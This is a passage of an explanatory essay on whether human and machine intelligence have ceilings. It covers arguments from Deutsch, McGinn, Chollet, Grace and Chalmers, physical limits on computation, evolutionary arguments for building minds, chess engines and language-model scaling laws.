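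Deutsch answers that technology will speed up human thought as well. It might, but a person whose brain had a million times its present speed and memory would be far beyond the current human level. On this reading, his claim is about what people could become, and it is compatible with a low ceiling for the brains they have now.

### A proof that needs 10,000 facts

Whether a person could understand a proof that relies on 10,000 facts depends on how the facts combine. The table assumes that each check takes a minute and a working year has 2,000 hours.

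| What the proof requires | Number of checks | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each fact once | 10,000 | about 4 weeks |
| Checking every pair of facts | about 50 million | about 420 years |
| Checking every group of three | about 167 billion | about 1.4 million years |

Mathematicians avoid most of this work by grouping. If every ten facts combine into one intermediate result, every ten of those into a larger one, and so on, the proof has four levels and nobody has to think about more than ten things at once. One person could work through all 1,111 steps in about seven months, at an hour each, and would understand the proof in the ordinary sense, by seeing how each part supports the next.

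Grouping works only if the proof can be divided into parts. If the conclusion depends on a pattern across all 10,000 facts that no smaller group shows, a person can still follow a checking procedure on paper and learn that the theorem is true. A mind able to hold all the facts together might also see why it is true. Deutsch could fairly describe this as a difference in memory, but a large enough difference in memory becomes a difference in understanding, because the person would have to trust a proof that the other mind understood.

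Lifespan sets another limit. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for 50 years, reads about 2 billion words. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs within a given formal system, although a stronger system may shorten them. If an explanation is too long to read in a lifetime and has no shorter version, no one person can understand it, even if someone with unlimited time could.

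Explanations of practical importance may seldom be too hard for people to follow. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. According to Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the mathematician Terence Tao then used AI to help him understand the solution. A machine made the discovery, but a person could still follow the explanation, as Deutsch would predict. One case doesn't show that this will continue.

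### Chimpanzees and closed minds

The most intuitive objection to Deutsch compares us with chimpanzees, our nearest relatives. Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* argues that chimpanzees would never learn enough quantum mechanics to build a particle accelerator, even if they lived for a million years and had the best human teachers throughout. Humans and chimpanzees are similar species, so it would be odd if humans were the only animals without such a limit.

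The idea that people can understand anything would be less odd if a small change in a mind's design could greatly widen the range of things it can understand. *The end of science* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) compares other animals to adding machines and people to programmable computers. The two kinds of machine have similar parts, but an adding machine can only add, while a programmable computer can do any calculation for which it has the time and memory. People have certainly crossed some line of this kind, since they can learn to follow any set of written rules and chimpanzees cannot. The comparison doesn't show whether there is another line above us. We also can't find out by listing the things we are unable to think of, because we would have to think of them to list them.

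The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory. A theory closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and one closed to a monkey may be open to us. He describes a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, so although it might notice the puzzles that atoms explain, it would never be able to solve them.

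McGinn believes we are in this position with the question of how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward shows us our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a complete theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes, and that to understand the theory we would have to grasp that experience, which we cannot do.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses having a true theory with being able to grasp it intuitively. For example, probably nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but anyone can work out how many corners it has. Moving a square in a new direction traces out a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction traces out a tesseract, so a tesseract has 16 corners, two for each of the cube's eight.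 Physicists similarly predict quantum experiments with great accuracy while finding the theory hard to make sense of. McGinn's evidence is mainly that consciousness baffles us, but science has made progress on baffling subjects before.

This reply defeats McGinn's argument but supports Deutsch less than it seems to, because if people can use a theory but never grasp it, another mind might understand it better than we do.

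McGinn thinks it dogmatic to claim that our species can know everything at its present stage of evolution, and asks how the same claim would have sounded if made about Cro-Magnon man. But the example works against him, as a thought experiment by Boudry and colleagues shows. They imagine alien scientists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and conclude that humans, whose brains have adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity, will never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, because people with essentially the same brains later did. Boudry and colleagues therefore ask anyone who says a problem is permanently beyond human understanding to show that no future combination of tools and methods could make it understandable. Deutsch's claim should meet the same standard, and he hasn't shown that some combination will always work.

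### Chollet's nearly round ball

Chollet compares intelligence to a ball, which can get only so round. In the post that Towell quotes, Chollet writes, "At some point it's already pretty damn spherical and any improvement is marginal." If people are already close to that limit, as Towell says he believes, machines have little room to surpass us. Hutter doubted that people are close to optimal but could not rule it out.

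People need far less experience to learn language than AI models do, which is evidence for Chollet's view. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. But evolution built brains ready to learn language and recognise objects, and Chollet's definition requires correcting for such built-in knowledge. The token count also leaves out the great deal that people learn from sight and touch. The figures show that today's training methods are wasteful, but not that a better learner than a human is impossible.

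A machine that mastered unfamiliar tasks with clearly less practice than the best people need, after a fair correction for what it knew beforehand, would be evidence against Chollet. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by his foundation, ARC Prize, comes close to checking for this. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In spring 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1 per cent and that Chollet said a rapid rise would be real progress towards general intelligence.

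The rise took a few months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. With that software, it solved 96 per cent of the levels in fewer moves than the median person who completed them, and used 51.7 per cent fewer moves than people on average.

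Halving the number of moves is more than a marginal improvement, so ordinary human efficiency is well short of the best possible, at least in these games. The result is weaker evidence about learning in general, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of training and was compared with a median player rather than the best one. Chollet could reasonably say that the model drew on more experience but was no better at turning experience into skill.

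The model also did much worse when it had to rely on notes. This supports Towell's objection that a notebook cannot replace a larger working memory, though the result may not apply to people using notes.

### Whether the human range is narrow

Others infer from the similarity of human brains that intelligence must be able to go far beyond the human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls that level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" and points out that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and the village idiot. They often go on to conclude that AI will cross the human range almost instantly, since people at its two ends have nearly identical brains.

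Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects that conclusion. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which go hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. A slow one with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's repair to match the fastest, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. A car built from scratch that is as fast as the slowest rocket car may need two more centuries of engineering to do the same. People of different ability may likewise be better and worse copies of one design, and improving a copy is much easier than improving the design.

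Grace adds that harmful mutations could produce a wide range of ability by themselves. The balance between new mutations and the selection that removes them would set the spread of intelligence, however hard it was to design a better brain. She also notes that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passing the level of a dead person long ago was no sign that it would soon overtake the living.

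If harmful mutations did explain most of the variation in intelligence, the ceiling for the present human design would be a person who carried none of them, who might not be far above the most intelligent people alive. But common variants with tiny effects also account for part of the variation, so Grace's explanation can't be complete. She thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely, but argues that the spread in ability among people is poor evidence for it.

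Some also dispute that the range is narrow. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a forum post, estimates that the 90 IQ points between people three standard deviations below and above average correspond to a nearly hundredfold difference in the computation used to train a model. The estimate is rough because it treats AI test scores like IQ scores, but it shows how much the apparent width of the human range depends on the scale. The range looks narrow compared with the gap between humans and mice, but wide when measured in training computation.

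### Barely clever enough for civilisation

Bostrom puts humans at the opposite end from Chollet, suggesting that we are probably the least intelligent species able to start a technological civilisation. Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* adds dates to this argument. Evolution took about 50 million years to turn the brains of rat-like creatures into those of chimpanzees, and only about 5 million more to produce ours, with minor changes in structure. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. If intelligence had risen steadily over those 5 million years, the last 12,000 would have added only about a quarter of one per cent of the rise, so we would still be close to the minimum needed for civilisation.

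The dates are weaker evidence that farming began when humans reached a mental threshold than they seem. Human brains stopped growing about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. People started farming independently in the Near East, China, the Americas and New Guinea within several thousand years of one another, although their ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each population had only just reached the same threshold. Their common ancestors probably already had the ability, and the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age made farming worthwhile.

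Deutsch attributes this delay mainly to culture. He notes that for hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of innovation but invented almost nothing, and progress was so slow that hardly anyone benefited from it within a lifetime. He infers that evolution enlarged our ancestors' brains because bigger ones helped them copy complicated skills, and that traditional societies then suppressed new ideas. Nobody can observe how strictly prehistoric parents enforced tradition, and small populations could also explain much of the slowness. Still, if climate, population size or custom determined when civilisation began, people may have been well above the minimum intelligence it required long before then.

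Deutsch and Bostrom could both be right, because the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation could be close to the maximum. The ability to create explanations might be both that minimum and the last major threshold, so that any mind above ours would differ only in speed and memory.

### Writing, tools and institutions

People have often used tools to get past the limits of their brains. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications, and hardly anyone can keep track of the results mentally, but a schoolchild can do it with a pencil because writing stores what memory would lose. Instruments turn X-rays and gravitational waves into pictures and numbers that people can take in. No climate scientist could work out the behaviour of the atmosphere unaided, so computers running mathematical models do most of the calculation.

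Tools can extend intuition as well as memory. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain so fast that it keeps falling around the Earth. Once physicists were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could describe the atom as a small solar system. That picture was wrong in important ways, but it helped students towards a better one. Boudry and colleagues observe that experienced physicists, unlike beginners, can often sense that an answer in quantum mechanics is wrong before doing the calculation. The limits of intuition can therefore move, at least for people who train for years.

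Other people are the most powerful aid. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community as a whole does. Similarly, about 420 people could check all the pairs of facts in the earlier proof within a year, although none of them would know the whole proof.

Adding people to a team creates a problem like the one larger brains face. A team of 420 has about 88,000 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and speech is far slower than the signals between brain regions. Larger teams must therefore split into specialised groups, and an idea that depends on facts held by several groups has to wait until somebody brings those facts together. Boudry and colleagues expect scientific progress to become steadily harder without ever becoming impossible.

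## Which of the brain's limits apply to machines

Some of the brain's limits come from physics and apply to any machine, while others come from having a body made of cells. Brains are slow because axons carry signals slowly, and teams of people are slow to combine ideas because speech is slow. Computers avoid both problems but have limits of their own.

### Speed and distance

A signal moving at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it covers about 2,000 kilometres in the same time, a little more than the distance from Madrid to Berlin. A computer could therefore be spread over much of Europe and signals would still cross it as quickly as they cross a brain. In a data centre 100 metres long, the crossing takes half a microsecond, 1/20,000 of the time it takes in a brain.

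Processors also work much faster than neurons, which cancels much of this advantage. A processor running at 3 gigahertz completes a step, called a clock cycle, every third of a nanosecond. Light in fibre travels less than 7 centimetres in that time, so it takes about 1,500 clock cycles to cross the data centre. A signal crosses a brain in only about five of the brain's own steps, because it needs about 2 milliseconds to pass a synapse. A processor that needed an answer from the far end of the building after every step would spend nearly all its time waiting.

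Engineers deal with this problem much as the cortex does, with dense connections nearby and sparse ones further away. NVIDIA's figures for Rubin, its 2026 AI processor, imply that each chip can exchange 3.6 terabytes of data a second with others in the same rack, but only 0.2 terabytes a second with the rest of the building.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd generalises this comparison by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a computer by the time one operation takes. The higher this ratio, the more of its work the computer has to do in separate parts that rarely communicate. Since nothing travels faster than light, the wiring trade-off that larger brains face applies to machines too, but at a much larger scale. If a machine filling a 100-metre building waited for a signal to cross it before every step, it would still take two million steps a second,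 while a brain doing the same would take a hundred.

### Size, birth and lifespan

A computer does not have to fit through a pelvis or inside a skull. Hofman's geometrical limit, at which a growing cortex squeezes out the rest of the brain, does not apply to computers either. NVIDIA describes a site with 40,000 Rubin processors that uses 100 megawatts, as much power as five million brains. Money, electricity and signal delays limit how large such a site can usefully be, but none of them sets a fixed maximum.

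Lifespan matters less for machines than for people because engineers can copy what a machine has learned, whereas nobody can copy a person's skills in this way. A network with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a link carrying 1.6 terabits a second can transfer in five seconds. Training may take months, but it has to happen only once because every copy starts with the same skills. Chips wear out, but engineers can move the weights to new ones.

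### Energy, heat and noise

Food limits the brain to about 20 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, a single Rubin processor draws about 1,800 watts, about as much as 90 brains. Energy limits machines too, but engineers can build more power stations.

Heat is a tighter limit for computers than for brains. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the 72 Rubin processors in one rack give off about 130 kilowatts, as much as 1,300 people at rest, and NVIDIA cools them with liquid. Heat is also the main reason processors still run at a few gigahertz, as they did twenty years ago. Faster switching would generate more heat than engineers could easily remove.

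Random motion disturbs electrons in a transistor as it does ion channels in an axon. Chip designers keep the electrical states for 0 and 1 far enough apart that chance rarely turns one into the other. They can also have the computer store each bit three times and take the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Noise therefore restricts computers much less than it restricts thin axons, though greater reliability takes more energy. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports, from measurements that could count single electrons, that energy efficiency in silicon memory fell as erasure became more accurate. Laughlin's comparison of ion channels to valves on springs describes the same trade-off.

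### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a minimum energy for erasing information. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so when a computer erases a bit, the difference between 0 and 1 has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of surrounding molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is

E = kT ln 2

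where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvins, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase about 350 billion billion bits.

Brains are hard to compare with this limit because neurons do not do arithmetic, so they have no operations to count. A common substitute is the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to imitate them. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites about 1,000 operations a second per neuron for very simple models and 1.2 million for models that reproduce a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically. For 100 billion neurons, that is between 10¹⁴ and about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table compares these figures with the operations NVIDIA lists for its 100-megawatt site, which uses less energy per operation when the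 arithmetic is less precise, with fewer bits per number.

| System | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, simple neuron models | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² |
| Brain, electrically realistic models | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Rubin site, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Rubin site, 4-bit arithmetic | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Landauer's limit, single bits erased | no fixed rate | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |

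Depending on which rows one compares, the chips are four times as efficient as the brain or nearly 4,000 times less efficient. More detailed models of neurons would put the brain further ahead. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum. That result assumes that the brain performs up to 6 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second and that each one erases 128 bits, but there is little reason to think neurons work this way. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times the minimum, and their estimate relies less on treating the brain as a digital computer.

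*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) puts the energy use of modern computers at about a billion times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. By NVIDIA's figures, a 4-bit operation uses about 17 million times that minimum. The gap per erased bit is smaller, because each arithmetic operation consists of many simpler ones that also erase bits.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports a far larger gap for language models, which use 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy needed to erase the information in each token, counted as about 12 bits. This implies that a token takes about a third of a joule, enough for some 7 trillion 4-bit operations on Rubin chips. Most of the gap therefore comes from the number of operations a model does for each token. Better chips cannot reduce that number, although a better method might, and nobody knows how few operations would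 be enough.

Silicon will probably stop improving well before it reaches Landauer's limit, because of limits specific to that hardware, as the brain's limits are specific to neurons. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) proposes a more realistic minimum, the energy it takes to charge and discharge a transistor each time it switches. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes much of the excess energy use in ordinary chips to the heat released when the tiny capacitors that store bits discharge. Even extremely slow erasure did not reach Landauer's limit in that paper's experiment, because the memory cells could not start from the balanced state that perfectly efficient erasure requires.

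Another kind of computer might avoid Landauer's limit altogether, because the limit applies only when information is lost. A NOT operation, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because the input can be worked out from the output. An AND operation, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information, because an output of 0 could come from three pairs of inputs. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible operations like NOT, which have no minimum energy use. Lloyd points out that a real machine would still use energy to remove its errors.

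### The most computation a kilogram can do

Physics also limits the speed of computation. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system, living or artificial, could process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. He reasoned that a system cannot use more energy to represent information than the energy equivalent of its mass, E = mc², and that quantum physics limits how finely one can distinguish energies in a given time.

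Lloyd derived a similar limit from a later theorem, which sets a minimum time for a quantum system to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. The more energy the system has, the shorter this time is. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations a second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among many parts doesn't change the total, because each part gets less of the energy and runs more slowly.

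Nobody could use Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a kilogram of matter in one litre. To reach this speed and use all its possible memory, it would have to turn all its mass into energy, at a temperature of about 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require about as much power as the Sun gives off. For ordinary matter, in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit, Lloyd calculated a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers this to 10³⁹ for work done one step at a time, and the limit for the ultimate laptop by a factor of a thousand to a billion.

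Brains and chips are both far below these limits. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and even if it performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, that is about 10²³ times less than Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter. A Rubin processor would be about as far below if it and its share of the cooling and wiring weighed only a kilogram, but they weigh much more, so the gap is larger.

### Why these limits do not measure intelligence

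We can learn little about a machine's intelligence from the number of operations it performs unless we know what those operations achieve. Suppose a workshop has 300 jobs with different due dates, does one at a time, and wants to keep the longest delay past a due date as short as possible. There are about 3 × 10⁶¹⁴ possible orders. Checking them all would take the ultimate laptop about 10⁵⁶⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. But doing the jobs in order of due date always minimizes the longest delay, and a cheap calculator can sort them with about 2,500 comparisons. Bremermann reached the same conclusion from his own limit, writing that problems with vast numbers of possibilities need better methods as well as more computing.

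The limits rule out intelligence that grows forever through added speed, because any finite supply of matter and energy allows only finite computing. They do not show where that growth would stop, because no formula converts operations per second into ability. A machine might need less computing than a brain to match a person, or far more, depending on its program.

### What evolution shows about building minds

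Whether engineers can find a program as good as the brain's is a separate question from whether the hardware is fast enough. Shulman and Bostrom examined the argument from evolution that Chalmers and others use to show that they can:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It was therefore not extremely hard for evolution to do so.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, which has no foresight, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
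4. Engineers will therefore probably build human-level machine intelligence before long.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it.

One version of the argument relies on simulating evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons exist in animals at any time, most of them in insects, and asked how much computing it would take to simulate that many for a billion years within one year. Their figures work out to between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, although they give 10³¹ for the lower end. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site would be about five trillion times slower than the lower figure of 10³⁴. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's wasted effort, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would cut the requirement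 by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. They therefore thought the more general argument, that the problem can't be too difficult, was easier to defend.

Both versions depend on step 2, which is vulnerable to an observation selection effect. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life. Anyone who wondered about the question would still live on a planet where it had appeared. Our own existence may therefore be poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

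How much the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Imagine a million planets with life, where intelligence evolves on half of them if it evolves easily and on just one if it doesn't. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers that exist. Every observer will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether there are 500,000 such planets or one, so our existence favours neither possibility. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence that there are many observers. If every planet with intelligence has the same number of observers, this multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 500,000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

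Under the self-sampling assumption, we need more evidence, and it must come from something that our own existence did not require, such as the evolution of octopuses. Their last common ancestor with us was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses learn, remember and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. Evolution therefore seems able to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. It may still have needed luck to produce the nervous system itself, which all these animals inherited. In his slides, Shulman adds that the step from a clever animal to a human may have been the hard one, and no other species is known to have made it.

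The timing of our appearance also suggests that intelligence did not require a long series of unlikely steps. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have an hour to pick a series of locks, and considers only those who succeed. If n of the locks would each normally take much longer than an hour and the rest take almost no time, the chance that a successful person finished within a fraction f of the hour is about fⁿ. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so we appeared about 80 per cent of the way through. With seven hard steps, intelligence would appear this early on about 21 per cent of the planets that produce it. With a hundred, it would do so on fewer than one in a billion. But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, and even one step could be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

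In a reply to his critics, Chalmers accepted that these doubts should give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He relied more on the possibility of brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Machines now outdo experts at some tasks, so there is less need to judge from evolution whether machine intelligence is possible. The evolutionary argument also supports only the possibility of human-level machines, because evolution has not produced anything more intelligent for engineers to match.

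### Extendible methods

To get beyond the human level, Chalmers needs a further argument, which depends on how people first create a machine as intelligent as themselves:

1. If they create one, they will do so by an extendible method, one that they can easily improve.
2. They will then be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce a machine more intelligent than any person.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition, so the argument depends on step 1. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent than the original. But an emulation could run faster than the original, and researchers could experiment on it to find an extendible method. Chalmers expected ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since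 programmers can nearly always improve a program. Today's leading AI systems are built with machine learning.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that a method only needs to be extended far enough to pass the best human, because the more intelligent machines it produces could then find better methods.

Chalmers sees little reason to think that people are already at or near the maximum possible intelligence. He grants that physics and the theory of computing may limit intelligence, but argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper bound so recently. This is a good reply to the claim that people are near the maximum, because evolution had no tendency to stop there.

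That argument is weaker against the claim that we are at a local maximum, with no easy path from our kind of brain to anything better. Evolution does tend to stop at such places, and human brains stopped growing about 300,000 years ago. Chalmers replies that there are so many ways to change a mind that all of them are unlikely to be blocked at once. He adds that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a promising design without passing through worse ones. And if scarce food and difficult births stopped our brains from growing, the halt is little evidence of where machines will stop.

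Chalmers thought perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to runaway growth was diminishing returns, where each generation gains less than the last, as in Walsh's example. He doubted that returns would diminish in this way, because fairly small differences in ability between people lead to large differences in what they design. Turing, for instance, could design a computer when an average person could not. This comparison is only suggestive, since Turing also had an unusual education and worked at the right time.

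Even if machines could not reason much better than people, they could work faster and in greater numbers. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of brilliant people achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project. It would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the whole team. Faster thinking could have shortened the calculations, but the project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, which would still have taken far longer than a second.

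## What the record of larger and better AI systems shows

Machine learning is extendible in Chalmers's sense, and since he wrote, engineers have used it to build systems that surpass the best people in several fields. Chess has one of the longest records, and because perfect play exists, we can use it to judge how far people and machines are from a ceiling.

### Chess

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014. The best chess programs are rated about 3,600. A 700-point gap on the Elo scale means the weaker player is expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. The comparison is rough, because the programs' ratings come from games against each other. But the gap is large, since a version of the program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight.

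Most experts think that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, so players who make fewer mistakes should draw more often. In 2018 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself, met Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, in a match of 1,000 games. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Programs have since improved so much that nearly all games in computer championships would end in draws if the organisers didn't start them from unbalanced openings.

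A perfect player that won 2 games out of 100 against today's best program and drew the rest would score 51 per cent, which would put it only 7 Elo points higher. If programs are that close to perfect, ratings in ordinary chess can hardly rise further, however intelligent the player. Draws between top programs don't prove that they are, though, because two programs that misjudge the same position may draw a game that a perfect player would have won.

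Chess endgames show more directly how far people are from the ceiling. By working backwards from all the possible endings, computers have built tables that give the correct move in every position with seven pieces or fewer. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used such tables to check moves from real games, counting a move as a blunder if it changed the result that perfect play would give. Amateurs blundered often, and even the best players made a significant number of mistakes.

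In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a king and queent against a king and rook, which textbooks treat as a routine win. A computer defended using a complete table of the ending, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, though perfect play would have needed only 31 moves.

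### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Part of the gap between people and machines in chess consists of ideas that people can learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that accompanied its preference for one line of play over another. They accepted a pattern as a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it, and only if it was largely absent from human games.

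Four top grandmasters then worked on the positions in three stages:

1. They chose their own moves in positions that illustrated a concept.
2. They saw the moves that AlphaZero preferred in those positions.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concept.

All four grandmasters did better on the puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's moves. Four players are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people knew, but that people can understand it.

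That conclusion fits Deutsch's view that people can understand anything, but the first test limits its scope. By keeping only concepts that a weaker player could learn, the team excluded any that were too hard to teach. Endgame tables may contain examples. In one seven-piece position, the shortest forced win takes 549 moves, and strong players can find no plan in most of them, so they can follow the win without understanding it.

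### How error falls as networks grow

Chess programs improved through better methods as well as larger networks and faster computers, so we can't tell from their record how much size alone adds. Engineers have measured the effect of size more carefully in language models.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 90 per cent would have a loss of 0.11 on that token. At 50 per cent the loss would be 0.69, and at 1 per cent it would be 4.6. The scaling law describes how the average loss falls:

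L = L∞ + (N/N₀)^(−α)

- L is the loss on text that the model has not seen.
- N is the resource that engineers increase, such as the number of weights, the amount of training text or the computation used in training.
- N₀ is a constant that sets the scale.
- α (alpha) determines how quickly the loss falls.
- L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect predictor because the text is partly random.

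The term (N/N₀)^(−α) is the reducible error, the only part of the loss that a larger N can remove. Halving it requires multiplying N by 2^(1/α). If α is 0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The table assumes α = 0.1 and an irreducible loss of 1.

| Resources (N/N₀) | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| about 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| about 1 million | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| about 1 billion | 0.125 | 1.125 |

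Under such a scaling law, the loss never stops falling, which supports the claim that adding resources keeps helping. But each halving of the loss takes a thousand times more resources than the last.

The computation needed to halve the error depends heavily on α. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, fitted curves without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for computation, which would mean that each halving takes about a million times as much. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that engineers had been building networks too large for their training text. A network with 70 billion weights, trained on much more text, did better than one with 280 billion that had used about the same computation.

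Hoffmann's formula includes a floor and separate terms for weights and text, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. Halving the error above the floor therefore takes about 8 times as many weights and 12 times as much text, or about 90 times the computation. Part of the difference from the 2020 result comes from the floor, because fitting a curve that levels off towards a floor without including one makes returns look much poorer than they are.

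Both laws describe what happened when engineers enlarged networks using the methods of their day. A new method can change the constants. If it achieves the same loss with a tenth of the resources, N₀ falls tenfold. With α at 0.1, this reduces the reducible error by about 21 per cent without extra computing.

### Why a floor on error is not a ceiling on intelligence

A text that records the tosses of a fair coin has an irreducible loss of 0.69 per toss. As in Legg and Hutter's coin game, a superintelligence could predict the tosses no better than a child who knows the coin is fair. The irreducible loss measures how random the text is and does not limit a system's other abilities.

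Average loss also hides the abilities that matter most. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem. If a model raises its probability for each of those answers from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent, it goes from almost never solving the problems to nearly always solving them, but its average loss falls by less than 0.001. Near the floor, a tiny improvement in prediction could therefore accompany a large improvement in reasoning.

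Training on human writing also doesn't limit a predictor to human ability. A web page might list products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicted the factors would have to recover them from the product, which no person or known program can do in a reasonable time for large enough numbers. Text also contains the results of experiments that surprised the people who wrote them down.

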